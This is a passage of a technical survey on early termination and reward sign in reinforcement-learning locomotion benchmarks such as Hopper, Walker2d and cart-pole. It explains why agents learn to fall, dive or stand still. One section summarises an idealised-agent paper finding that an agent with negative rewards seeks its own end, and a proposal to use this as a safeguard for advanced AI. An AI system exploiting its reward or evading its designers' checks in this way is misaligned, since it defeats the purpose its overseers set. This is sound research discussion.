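In mountain car, a car has to rock to build enough speed to climb out of a valley. The reward is negative everywhere below the target, so the car loses fewer points by arriving sooner, which is the purpose of the task. The acrobot, a two-link arm that swings itself upright, also has a negative reward almost everywhere, but it has no termination rule to exploit.

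Cart-pole swing-up has the combination that causes trouble, a termination rule for failure and a reward that starts out negative. The pole begins a failed attempt hanging down, and the reward is the cosine of its angle from upright, or −1 per step while it hangs. Duan and colleagues used episodes of 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. If the pole hangs for the whole episode, the return is

$$-\frac{1 - 0.99^{500}}{1 - 0.99} \approx -99.3$$

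Without a penalty, a cart that left the track after 50 steps would lose only 39.5 points. The penalty of 100 removes this advantage. If the cart leaves after $k$ steps with the pole still hanging, its return is

$$-\frac{1 - 0.99^k}{1 - 0.99} - 100 \times 0.99^k = -100$$

whatever $k$ is. Leaving the track is therefore always slightly worse than letting the pole hang until the time limit. A cart that gets the pole upright after 50 steps and keeps it there earns about +20.

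Duan and colleagues don't explain why they set the penalty at 100. It equals $1/(1-0.99)$, the most that a hanging pole could lose at this discount factor, which suggests that they chose it to cancel the incentive to leave, but it may just be a round number. Without discounting, the penalty is too small to do this. A cart that leaves after 50 steps scores −150, while one that lets the pole hang for all 500 steps scores −500. Their results table reports undiscounted returns, so the cart that left early would look better there.

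Walker is the only rllab locomotion task that has a termination rule but no alive bonus, so its reward is slightly negative whenever the walker isn't moving forward. With random torques between −1 and 1, the control cost is 0.01 per step, so continuing forever is worth about −1. The benchmark's random policy averaged −1.7 per episode on Walker and +8.4 on Hopper, which has a bonus. A Walker that fell on its first step would have scored slightly better than the random policy.

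This is a weak incentive. Moving forward at one centimetre per second is enough to cancel the control cost, and falling forward earns more reward than falling in place. The REINFORCE policies that jumped forward and fell over were collecting positive reward, so they are examples of diving. Without an alive bonus, they lost less reward by falling, but the jump was worthwhile even without the prospect of negative future rewards.

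A program with negative returns doesn't always learn to end the episode early. In the same benchmark, Relative Entropy Policy Search, an algorithm that limits how far each update moves from earlier experience, averaged −37 points on Walker over all of training, while an immediate fall would have scored close to zero. Duan and colleagues found that this algorithm often settled early on a poor policy and depended heavily on its starting policy. The standard deviation across its five runs was 38 points, so one or two bad runs may account for much of the average.

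### How low the termination reward must be

The cart-pole penalty is a special case of a result by Sun and colleagues. They turn a task in which the policy must respect a constraint into an ordinary task that ends as soon as the policy breaks the constraint, at which point it receives a termination reward $r_e$. In Proposition 1, they state that both tasks have the same best policy if $r_e$ is "sufficiently small", meaning far enough below zero.

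The proof compares two groups of policies. With $\Pi^c$ for the policies that respect the constraint, $H$ for the full length of the episode and $h_\pi$ for the step at which a policy $\pi$ breaks the constraint, the best achievable return is

$$\max\left\{\max_{\pi \in \Pi^c}\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t,\;\; \max_{\pi \notin \Pi^c}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h_\pi} r_t + r_e\right)\right\}$$

Only the second group receives $r_e$. If $r_e$ is low enough, every policy in that group is worse than the best one in the first. The required value depends on the rewards. If the best healthy policy lost 0.33 points per step for 1,000 steps, a robot could avoid losing about 330 points by falling at once, so $r_e$ would have to be below about −330.

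With Gym's standard rewards, $r_e = 0$ is nearly low enough to discourage all falls. A good Hopper earns thousands of points by staying healthy, so a policy that falls halfway through scores much lower. The exceptions are falls in the last few steps, such as the "photo finish" lunge. If such a lunge gains 5 points, $r_e$ has to be below −5 to outweigh the gain.

Proposition 1 covers only the best policy. During training, the program compares the policies it has found so far, all of which may have negative returns. The termination reward then also has to outweigh the losses of a mediocre policy.

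In Sun and colleagues' maze experiments, a program has 32 steps to reach a goal without touching lava, and loses 0.1 points for every step it spends away from the goal. With a termination reward of −1, a program that couldn't find the goal would lose fewer points by stepping into the lava whenever it had more than ten steps left. Sun and colleagues used −10, a bigger loss than the 3.2 points from wandering for the entire episode, though they don't give this as their reason.

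They used −1 for Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, and removed the alive bonus during training to make returns with and without termination comparable. At the standard control weights, Hopper would then lose 0.1 points by continuing forever with random torques, and Walker2d would lose 0.2, so falling is worse for both. Humanoid would lose about 9 points, so it would do better to fall than to keep moving randomly. All three robots still learned to move forward with termination on. Humanoid, like Ant, can lose less by using less torque, and it earns positive reward as soon as it makes some progress.

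In three navigation tasks, Sun and colleagues found that lowering the termination reward led to fewer violations but also to less reward on the task itself. They describe the resulting behaviour as over-conservative.

### A proof for an idealised agent

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies the sign condition for a theoretical agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves and always picks the highest-value action. In the paper's model, the probabilities of the agent's possible next observations can add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the agent observes nothing more, which the paper defines as death.

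They prove that this kind of death has the same value as entering an absorbing state with a reward of zero, which is also how Gymnasium defines termination. Two results follow:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. Such an action has a value of zero. The proof assumes that some available action has a nonzero value, and with non-negative rewards that value must be positive.
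- If rewards are always negative, the agent chooses certain death whenever it can. Every other action has a negative value, so zero is the best it can get.

Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues find this striking because, in the standard theory, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. That theory assumes that rewards continue forever under every policy, but here the reward for death stays at zero while all the others shift.

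The two theorems aren't enough to predict what Gym's robots will do. The robots' rewards can be positive or negative, and most of their falls are uncertain until shortly before they happen. A robot's learning algorithm also has to learn by trial and error that falling ends the episode.

Martin and colleagues show that AIXI, an agent that has to learn how its environment behaves during a single life, becomes increasingly confident that it won't die, even in a dangerous environment, because it can learn only from histories in which it survived. A Hopper's learning program has an advantage over AIXI because it starts a new episode after each fall and keeps the data from the fatal step. It can therefore learn either to avoid falls or to seek them, depending on the rewards.

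Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using negative rewards as a safeguard for advanced AI, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They add that such an agent would pose its own safety risk.

### Learned rewards with a built-in sign

The sign of the reward is easiest to overlook when a program learns the reward from examples. In *adversarial imitation learning*, a discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the expert rather than the robot, and the robot's reward increases with $D$. The next table shows several formulas for this reward, which differ in sign.

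| Reward formula | $D = 0.1$ (poor imitation) | $D = 0.5$ (indistinguishable) | $D = 0.9$ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | +0.11 | +0.69 | +2.30 | towards survival |
| $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | towards ending early |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | −2.20 | 0 | +2.20 | depends on the stage of training |

The first formula is common in GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning), the method that established this approach. The formula never gives a negative reward, so Hopper earns more by staying up, however badly it imitates the expert. This is why Hopper could learn to stay up from an untrained discriminator in the previous section's experiment.

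With the second formula, even perfect imitation loses points. A Hopper that hops exactly like the expert gets −0.69 per step, for a value of −69 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If another Hopper moves so badly that it gets −2.30 per step but falls after ten steps, its return is

$$-2.30 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99} \approx -22$$

The bad imitator wins because it stops sooner. Kostrikov and colleagues report that this formula leads to "collapsing" in tasks with an alive bonus.

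AIRL (Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning) uses the third formula, which can produce rewards of either sign. Most rewards are negative at the start of training because the discriminator can easily distinguish the robot from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents often learned to end the episode early to avoid more negative rewards, instead of imitating the expert. In Gym's tasks with an alive bonus, ending early means leaving the health bounds, usually by falling.

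This is the clearest documented case of locomotion agents learning to end their episodes because of negative rewards, although Kostrikov and colleagues describe it in general terms and don't name a robot. The studies of hand-written rewards discussed so far report robots that dive or stand still, but none that learned to fall immediately to escape a negative reward.

An always-positive reward causes the opposite problem in tasks that the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate it with three states: a start, a midpoint and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. Another policy goes from the start to the midpoint, back to the start, to the midpoint again and then to the goal. The first step makes up half of each policy's movements, so $D = 0.5$ and its reward is 0.69. The final step makes up half of the expert's movements but a quarter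 of the other policy's, so $D = 2/3$ and its reward is 1.10. The expert never steps back, so that step earns nothing. The returns at $\gamma = 0.99$ are

$$\text{expert: } 0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78$$

$$\text{detour: } 0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44$$

The detour earns 37% more, even though the discriminator has correctly identified the backward step as something the expert would never do.

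### Learning the reward of the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues trace both problems to the reward of zero that these methods implicitly assign after termination. They use the discriminator to set that reward too. They add a number to each observation that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 otherwise, and set the absorbing state's other numbers to zero. The discriminator then receives absorbing states from both the expert's and the robot's episodes, and learns how typical they are of the expert.

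Suppose the expert Hopper never falls. Absorbing states then come only from the robot's falls, and the discriminator assigns them a low $D$. If $D$ is 0.01, $\log D$ gives a reward of −4.6 on every step after a fall, or about −456 in total. Falling is now much worse than imitating the expert, which totals −69. If the expert instead usually ends the episode quickly because it has reached a goal, absorbing states are typical of the expert and get a higher reward. The same formula can therefore encourage survival in one task and a quick finish in another.

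The program could use the formula from the previous section to add the absorbing state's total future reward to the last reward. Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable than learning the absorbing state's value step by step.

They tested the remedy on two tasks for a simulated Kuka robot arm: reaching a given block as quickly as possible, and pushing one block next to another. People provided the examples by steering the gripper in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward and no treatment of absorbing states, the program failed completely even with 600 examples. With learned absorbing-state rewards, it quickly learned to imitate them.

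These tests support the remedy more directly than the comparison with GAIL on MuJoCo robots. There, the new method needed about a tenth as much experience on average, but it also reused old experience from a replay buffer, which accounts for much of the saving. Kostrikov and colleagues also tested AIRL's reward formula with and without learned absorbing-state rewards, and conclude that it too needs the correction to avoid early termination.

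### Why seals uses fixed-length episodes

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tests that isolate the effect of the reward's sign. In both, the program can move back and forth between two states for ten steps, or leave for a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first test, EarlyTerm+, and −1 in the second, EarlyTerm−. The best policy is therefore to keep moving between the two states in EarlyTerm+ and to leave as soon as possible in EarlyTerm−.

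They ran three published implementations of GAIL on both tests, with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third had the opposite results. Because all three are called GAIL, a researcher who compared them on Hopper could mistake a bias that happens to suit the task for better imitation.

A method that learns from comparisons between clips gave erratic results, scoring at expert level in some runs and at random level in others. Every clip had the same length and the same reward on each step, so comparing them could not show whether the reward should be positive or negative. The program kept whatever reward its network started with, so chance determined whether that reward favored continuing the episode or ending it.

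Even after the bias is corrected, an algorithm can score well on some common tasks with early termination by learning only that longer episodes are better, without learning how the expert moves. The documentation for imitation, a software library for this kind of learning, warns that such tasks can be solved by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward". It says the absorbing-state remedy lets all algorithms exploit this information equally but doesn't remove it. Christiano and colleagues dropped termination from their robot tasks to avoid revealing this kind of information.

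The test suite seals (Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications) therefore removes episode endings as a source of information about the reward. It includes versions of five Gym robots. According to the *imitation* library paper (2022), seals switches off early termination for Hopper, Ant and Walker, while HalfCheetah and Swimmer needed no such change. Because every episode is the same length, a learned reward cannot favour a policy just because its episodes last longer or end sooner.

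The imitation library enforces the same rule. By default, it stops with an error if a user trains GAIL, AIRL or a comparison-based method on episodes of varying length. It does not check episode length for behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each state and so never uses that length.

The documentation allows exceptions. If a robot hand has to solve a Rubik's cube, for example, ending the episode when the robot falls over reveals very little about how to solve the cube. Researchers may then keep the termination rule if they disclose it. The argument for keeping it is much weaker for Hopper, where staying upright is a large part of the task.

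Fixing the episode length alone doesn't remove the incentive to fall when the reward is hand-written. seals' *Utilities* describes a tool that replaces termination with an absorbing state, which repeats the last observation and gives a set reward, zero by default, until the time limit. With that default, a robot that would otherwise receive negative reward on every step still gains by entering the absorbing state, just as it gained by terminating under the original rule. In seals' Hopper, by contrast, the simulation continues after a fall, and the reward still penalizes the torques the robot applies on the floor.

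### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy changes a different part of the task.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger alive bonus | Enough to cover the average loss per step | Standing still becomes more attractive |
| Smaller control cost | A weight low enough for the bonus to cover | The final gait may waste torque |
| Penalty for falling | More than the robot could save by falling | Too large a penalty makes the policy over-cautious |
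| Learned absorbing-state reward | Examples from an expert | Episode endings still reveal information |
| Termination switched off | No tuning of the reward's sign | Training includes many steps on the floor |

For Ant, an alive bonus of 1.33 would raise the reward under random torques to zero, and a bonus of 4 would do so even at full torque. Lowering the control weight from 0.5 to 0.375 or 0.125, respectively, would do the same without increasing the reward for lying still. The Farama Foundation recommends starting with a control weight of zero for a new robot and raising it as needed. This also prevents motor use from making rewards negative while the policy is still close to random.

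A penalty for falling doesn't change the reward for healthy movement, but its size has to match the discount factor. The 100-point penalty in cart-pole swing-up is just large enough at a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.999, letting the pole hang for 500 steps loses about 394 points, so a cart that can't swing it up would do better by leaving the track at once. An alive bonus adjusts automatically, because the total bonus lost by falling grows with the discount factor.

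Zhao and colleagues' method for humanoid robots avoids much of this tuning because it makes termination neutral before subtracting any penalty for a fall. This works only if the program estimates the final state's value accurately. If it estimates −20 for a state that is really worth −60, falling is still 40 points better than continuing, before any penalty.

Switching termination off requires no estimate of what a fall is worth, but it can waste a lot of training. If an untrained Hopper falls after 20 steps and can't get up, it spends the remaining 980 steps of the episode on the floor.

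## Experiments with and without early termination

Researchers have tested how much early termination matters by leaving fallen robots in the simulation, and their results seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues trained Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid with TD3, and the robots learned to move forward with early termination but not without it. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (*Can we hop in general?*, 2024) removed termination from Hopper, and two of their three algorithms did about as well as they had with it.

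### Why the results on Hopper differ

Sun and colleagues also tried a version of TD3 with a recurrent network, which gives the policy a summary of the last few steps. It learned faster than plain TD3 on all three robots with termination on, but it too failed with termination off. They plot these results as learning curves and don't state how many runs each curve averages.

Voelcker and colleagues tested three algorithms with and without early termination, using 30 random seeds. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) learns directly from experience, while ALM (Aligned Latent Models) and MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization) also learn a model of how the robot moves. SAC and ALM had similar returns with and without termination, but MBPO performed worse without it.

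The two experiments probably rewarded a fallen Hopper differently. Sun and colleagues trained without the alive bonus, so a Hopper that slid along the floor earned as much as one that hopped at the same speed. Voelcker and colleagues describe the bonus as part of Gym's reward and mention no change to it. They don't explain how it worked with termination off, but if they kept the usual rule, a fallen Hopper missed out on the bonus of 1 point per step.

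A third set of results fits this explanation. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built versions of Hopper, Walker2d and Ant that never terminate, and replaced the health bounds with a penalty on height. Their reward for Hopper and Walker2d is

$$v - 0.1\,\lVert a \rVert^2 - 3\,(z - 1.3)^2 + 1$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, $a$ the action, $z$ the torso's height in metres and the final 1 an alive bonus for every step. A Hopper standing at 1.25 metres loses less than 0.01 points per step to the height term. With its torso at 0.2 metres, it loses 3.63.

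After a million training steps, with four seeds each, TD3 averaged 2,746 points on this Hopper and SAC averaged 3,020. The bonus accounts for 1,000 points of each score, so the TD3 policy must have moved forward at an average of at least 1.7 metres per second. On Walker2d, TD3 reached 3,294 and SAC 3,941.

| Hopper without termination | Reward for posture | Extra speed needed on the floor to match an upright robot | Result |
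|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | none | none | TD3 failed |
| Voelcker and colleagues | probably 1 point per healthy step | 1 m/s | SAC and ALM did about as well as with termination; MBPO struggled |
| Wang and colleagues | penalty on height | about 3.6 m/s | TD3 and SAC both learned |

TD3 failed in one of these experiments and succeeded in another, so the choice of algorithm can't be the whole explanation. The reward for posture is a more likely cause, but the experiments also differ in other ways. For example, the control cost in Wang and colleagues' Hopper has 100 times the standard weight. A cleaner test would turn off termination in Hopper and train TD3 with and without an alive bonus, changing nothing else.

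The bonus in such a test would have to stop when the robot falls. Sun and colleagues removed theirs because, without termination, it would always total 1,000 points for Hopper and Walker2d and 5,000 for Humanoid. This implies that their robots would have received it even while lying down, so it wouldn't have favored standing over lying down.

### How much faster robots learn with termination

Wang and colleagues also ran each task with early termination added. The next table gives the average scores after 200,000 steps, again with four seeds. SlimHumanoid is Humanoid with a shorter observation. It has no height penalty, but it keeps Humanoid's usual alive bonus for healthy steps.

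| Robot | TD3 without termination | TD3 with termination | SAC without termination | SAC with termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,245 | 1,057 | 726 | 1,816 |
| Walker2d | −74 | 3,300 | −416 | 2,216 |
| Ant | 956 | 260 | 507 | 2,013 |
| SlimHumanoid | 1,319 | 1,070 | 1,328 | 844 |

Scores from the two versions of a task are hard to compare when the policies are poor. A Hopper that moved at random scored −2,573 without termination, roughly what it would get for lying on the floor for the whole episode. With termination it scored 13, because the episode ended before the penalties could add up. A rise from a large negative score to a small positive one therefore doesn't show that the robot learned anything.

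Walker2d's gains are too large for this explanation. TD3 reached about 3,300 points in 200,000 steps with termination and in a million steps without it. The standard deviation across the four seeds was almost 2,000 points, so the fivefold reduction in steps is only a rough estimate.

Results for the other robots show no consistent pattern. Termination helped SAC on Hopper and Ant, but TD3 did better on both without it. On SlimHumanoid, both algorithms scored somewhat higher without termination, but all four averages are far below the 5,000 points a robot would earn by standing for a full episode. None of the runs got far enough to show which version is better for learning to walk.

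### Keeping the floor out of the training data

The usual argument for termination is that a fallen robot produces useless data. *DeepMimic*, a study in which simulated characters imitated recorded human movements, explains that a fallen character often can't resume its movement. Without termination, most of the early data would therefore come from characters struggling on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity to model them. The paper compares this to class imbalance, where a classifier has too few examples of the category that matters.

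In the same paper, the researchers tested the argument by training a humanoid with PPO in the Bullet simulator, with and without their ground-contact rule. Without the rule, every episode lasted 20 seconds. They also compared starting each episode in a fixed state with starting at a random moment of the recorded movement, which could be halfway through a flip.

| Movement | Termination and random starts | Termination only | Random starts only |
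|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest possible return. The researchers evaluated every policy with termination off and a fixed start, so the scores are directly comparable. Most scores come from a single training run, though the researchers report consistent behaviour across repeated runs.

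Without early termination, scores for the flips and the kick fell by more than half, while the score for walking hardly changed. A walking character probably learns early in training to stay upright, and after that little of its new data comes from time spent on the floor. A character learning a backflip keeps landing badly for much longer.

Without termination, some characters fell over and mimed the movement while lying on the ground. This still earned reward because three quarters of the reward's weight is on matching the joint angles and joint velocities in the recording, and a character can match many of these while lying down. Termination therefore removed useless data and also cut off the reward for a poor solution. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the robots could even earn full reward on the floor.

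Sun and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for faster learning. They consider tasks with a finite number of states and no randomness, and measure *regret*, the total reward that a program loses during learning compared with the best policy. They show that a suitable algorithm that uses termination can reduce the worst-case regret by a factor of at least

$$\frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|S_c|$ the number that violate the constraint. If 900 of 1,000 states are unhealthy, the factor is about 10. The argument assumes that a robot can never leave the unhealthy states once it has entered them. It applies well to a Hopper that can't get up, and less well to an Ant that can.

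A policy trained on this narrower data may also do badly in states outside it, a problem Sun and colleagues call "limited state visitation". To address this, they added the recurrent network to TD3, and it helped a great deal in a simple navigation task when every episode started from the same place.

### Changing the alive bonus with termination on

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) kept early termination and varied the alive bonus. They trained Walker2d with TD3 in PyBullet, using bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 with ten seeds for each. They then tested all the policies without the bonus so that the scores would be comparable.

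The standard bonus of 1 worked much better than a bonus of 0 or 5. With no bonus, the robot tended to fall forward and failed to find a basic walking gait. With a bonus of 5, it balanced in place and never took a step. Duan and colleagues had warned about both of these poor solutions, diving and standing still.

The result for a bonus of 0 seems to contradict that of Sun and colleagues, whose Walker2d agent, also trained with TD3, learned to move forward with termination and no bonus. The penalties may explain the difference. PyBullet's reward subtracts points for torque, unnecessary collisions and joints close to their limits, so without a bonus a clumsy walker can easily have a negative reward, and falling early then gives it a higher return. In MuJoCo, Walker2d's only penalty is a tiny control cost. Sun and colleagues also subtracted a point for each termination.

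The right bonus also depends on how the policy controls the motors. Reda and colleagues tried having the policy choose target angles for the joints while a simple controller supplied the torques. A robot can then stand still by repeating one set of angles, and Walker2d in particular got stuck doing this. To avoid this, they first trained it from a wider range of starting postures, then returned to the normal start once it had a basic gait.

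They tested how to handle the time limit, but not what happens when a fall no longer ends the episode. TD3 learned significantly better when its target still included the next state's value at the time limit, which supports what Pardo and colleagues found with PPO. Results improved most on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes reach the limit more often.

### Planning with a model of the robot

Early termination makes planning harder. A planning program has a model that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. Before each real step, the program uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions, picks the sequence with the highest total reward and carries out its first action. If falls end the episode, the program must also predict when the robot will fall, or it will count rewards from steps the robot will never reach.

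Wang and colleagues tested 11 model-based algorithms and described an "early termination dilemma". Model-free algorithms often learn faster with early termination, and the researchers considered it almost necessary for a body as complex as Humanoid. But they found no reliable way to combine it with planning.

Their clearest evidence comes from a planner that used the real simulator as its model, so its predictions were perfect. It searched with the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again near those.

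| Robot | No termination | Termination, ignored in planning | Termination, included in planning | Included, with 100-step plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 12,115 | 226 | 8,074 | 4,340 |
| Hopper | 3,232 | 257 | 261 | 818 |
| Walker2d | 7,720 | 255 | 105 | 6,310 |

The paper's main comparison uses the numbers from the third column, where the planner did not model termination after a fall. Much of the reported collapse therefore comes from planning for the wrong task. When the planner included termination, Ant recovered two thirds of its score. Walker2d recovered about four fifths, but only with longer plans.

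The length of a simulation step may explain why the robots need different plans. This planner usually worked best with plans of 20 to 30 steps. At the standard step lengths, 30 steps last 1.5 seconds for Ant but only 0.24 seconds for Hopper and Walker2d. A Hopper can be past the point of recovering from a fall 0.3 seconds before the fall ends the episode. A 30-step plan then includes the speed gained by lunging forward but not the fall, so diving looks best. Plans of 100 steps cover 0.8 seconds for Hopper and Walker2d and include more of these falls. Longer plans are also harder to search, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with length, and Ant's score fell by almost half with 100-step plans.

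Wang and colleagues then tried to make termination work with a *learned* model, using a planner called PETS (Probabilistic Ensembles with Trajectory Sampling). Hopper scored 1,125 without termination. With termination on, its score depended on how the planner handled a predicted fall:

- 702 if it ignored the fall;
- 802 if it counted zero reward after the fall;
- 129 if it subtracted a penalty for the fall;
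- 684 if it counted zero reward and the robot could also continue for up to 100 steps past the bounds, to provide data about what happens there.

Ant dropped from 1,166 points to between 82 and 171 under the same four schemes. The researchers also raised the planner's penalty for ending early by a factor of up to 30, and Ant still scored no more than about 206. When the planner used the real simulator instead of the learned model, with the same larger penalties, Ant usually scored around 8,000. The size of the penalty was therefore not the main problem. The learned model was probably too inaccurate to predict which actions would avoid a fall.

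MBPO, by contrast, did worse in Voelcker and colleagues' experiment when termination was off. One possible reason is that a fallen Hopper touches the floor with several parts of its body, and these contacts are hard to predict. MBPO uses its model to generate extra training data rather than to plan each step, so if this explanation is right, removing termination would fill that data with the movements the model predicts worst. Voelcker and colleagues don't test this, and they call for more work on such algorithms without termination.

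### Learning to predict termination

Some newer planners learn to predict termination along with everything else. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduce one called MRS.Q. Its model outputs the next state, the reward and the probability that the episode ends. The planner looks only three steps ahead and scores each sequence of actions as

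$$r_0 + \gamma\,c_1 r_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 r_2 + \gamma^3 c_3\,\hat{Q}(s_3)$$

where $c_t$ is 1 while the model predicts that the episode continues and 0 once it predicts an end. The last term is the estimated value of everything after the third step, so the planner doesn't need long plans to account for a later fall. It relies on the value estimate for that.

The planner rounds each predicted termination probability to 0 or 1, so a small error near one half can make it choose a much worse action. Suppose it plans three steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99, and a Hopper can hop safely for 3 points per step, with an estimated value of 300 afterwards. Hopping then scores 300 in total. A lunge earns 4 points per step but may end the episode on the second step. If the model predicts termination, the lunge scores about 8. If the model puts the probability at 49%, the planner treats the lunge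 as safe and scores it at about 303, assuming the same value afterwards. It therefore chooses the lunge, even though the expected score is about 158.

A missed termination also makes the planner rely on value estimates for states outside the health bounds. Real episodes stop there, so the value network has no data about what follows, and its estimate may be far too high.

Chang and colleagues increased the weight on termination errors in training from 0.1 to 1 because they consider termination predictions essential for accurate values. They didn't test this change separately. Their main remedy is to train ten value networks and use the lowest estimate. They tested their algorithm, MRS.Q, on five Gym robots for a million steps with ten seeds. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is TD3, it averaged 1.54. MR.Q, the algorithm it builds on, averaged 1.46 without planning and 0.67 with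 ordinary planning.

They also measured how planning changed each robot's score for MR.Q and for TD-MPC2, an established planning algorithm.

| Robot | Ends early when unhealthy | Effect of planning on MR.Q | Effect of planning on TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | yes | +166 | −1,901 |
| Hopper | yes | −1,990 | −784 |
| Humanoid | yes | −5,693 | −351 |
| Walker2d | yes | −5,870 | −1,963 |
| HalfCheetah | no | −8,395 | +6,502 |

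Planning lowered TD-MPC2's score on all four robots with health bounds and raised it only on HalfCheetah, which never terminates. This suggests that termination is the problem. MR.Q's results suggest otherwise, because its largest loss was on HalfCheetah.

Chang and colleagues attribute the losses to overestimated values. A planner searches for the actions with the highest estimates, so it tends to find actions the value network overrates. Termination may make these errors more harmful. When MRS.Q used the lower of two randomly chosen estimates instead of the lowest of ten, its Gym score dropped by 0.49. Its score hardly changed on the DeepMind Control Suite, whose similar tasks have no early termination. The researchers mention the lack of termination as a possible reason, along with the suite's smoother rewards.

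### Static poses instead of skills

Termination can also affect what a robot learns without a task reward. *Diversity Is All You Need* introduced DIAYN, the method that found hopping, balancing and diving on Gym's Hopper without one. DIAYN gives the policy a skill number, and a second network, the discriminator, predicts that number from the robot's state. The policy gets more reward when the number is easier to predict.

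Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment on the DeepMind Control Suite's Hopper. For each skill, the robot moved directly into a different pose and almost always held it after about the first 50 to 100 steps. The poses satisfied the method's objective because a discriminator can easily distinguish motionless poses, but they were of little use as skills for later tasks.

On Gym's Hopper, most of these poses would end the episode, because the height and angle bounds leave few distinct postures the robot can hold. Movement gives the policy more ways to make its skills distinguishable. The method's apparent preference for movement therefore came partly from the health bounds.

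The two Hoppers have different bodies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of termination. The DeepMind version has an extra torso joint and a fourth motor, which allow more poses. Voelcker and colleagues ran SAC, ALM and MBPO on Gym's Hopper with termination removed, but they don't report the same test for DIAYN.

The differences between the two versions also affect ordinary training. SAC solved Gym's Hopper but performed poorly on the DeepMind version, where ALM and MBPO got no reward even after some tuning. The missing termination can't be the main reason, since SAC and ALM still worked on Gym's Hopper without it. TD-MPC2 does well on the DeepMind version, so planning with a learned model can work on a Hopper that never terminates.

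### Recovering from a fall

A policy trained with termination is not trained to get up, because every fall ends the episode. It may therefore be unable to get up if it falls in a setting where the simulation continues.

The closest evidence comes from Reda and colleagues, who started trained robots in unfamiliar postures. Each joint normally starts within 0.1 radians of its standard angle, but in the test they drew the starting angles from a set fraction of each joint's full range. The table compares policies trained only on normal starts with policies trained on the same wide range of starts used in the test.

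| Robot | Fraction of joint range | Trained on normal starts | Trained on wide starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,287 | 1,623 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 397 | 995 |
| Walker2d | 0.3 | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2d | 0.5 | 199 | 1,793 |
| Ant | 1 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,118 | 2,002 |

Walker2d lost most of its score in postures it hadn't practised, even though it could walk from them after training on them. HalfCheetah was the only robot that did as well with normal training as with training on those postures. It is also the only one of the four without a fall rule, so its policy may have learned to recover from stumbles during ordinary episodes. Reda and colleagues explain its results on widely varied starting positions differently, arguing that HalfCheetah and Ant are stable on the ground and so quickly settle into similar positions wherever they start.

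These robots began with bent joints, not lying on the floor. *DeepMimic* includes characters that get up, but only because the researchers trained separate policies to imitate people rising from their front and from their back, which scored 0.89 and 0.84. The researchers combined these with policies for flips, rolls and kicks, and used their estimated values to choose which one took over. When the character fell, the program switched to the right way of getting up without a hand-written rule. A policy can therefore learn to recover if its training episodes start on the ground. The usual rule ends an episode when the torso touches the floor, which would have stopped these episodes at once, so the researchers presumably relaxed it for these movements.

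Neither study compares how policies trained with and without termination behave after a real fall. Researchers could run this comparison on the Hoppers that Voelcker and colleagues trained with SAC, since both versions learned to hop. They would start each robot on the floor, leave termination off and count how often it was hopping again within, say, five seconds. Return alone wouldn't show whether a Hopper had recovered, because one trained without termination might collect reward by sliding along the floor.
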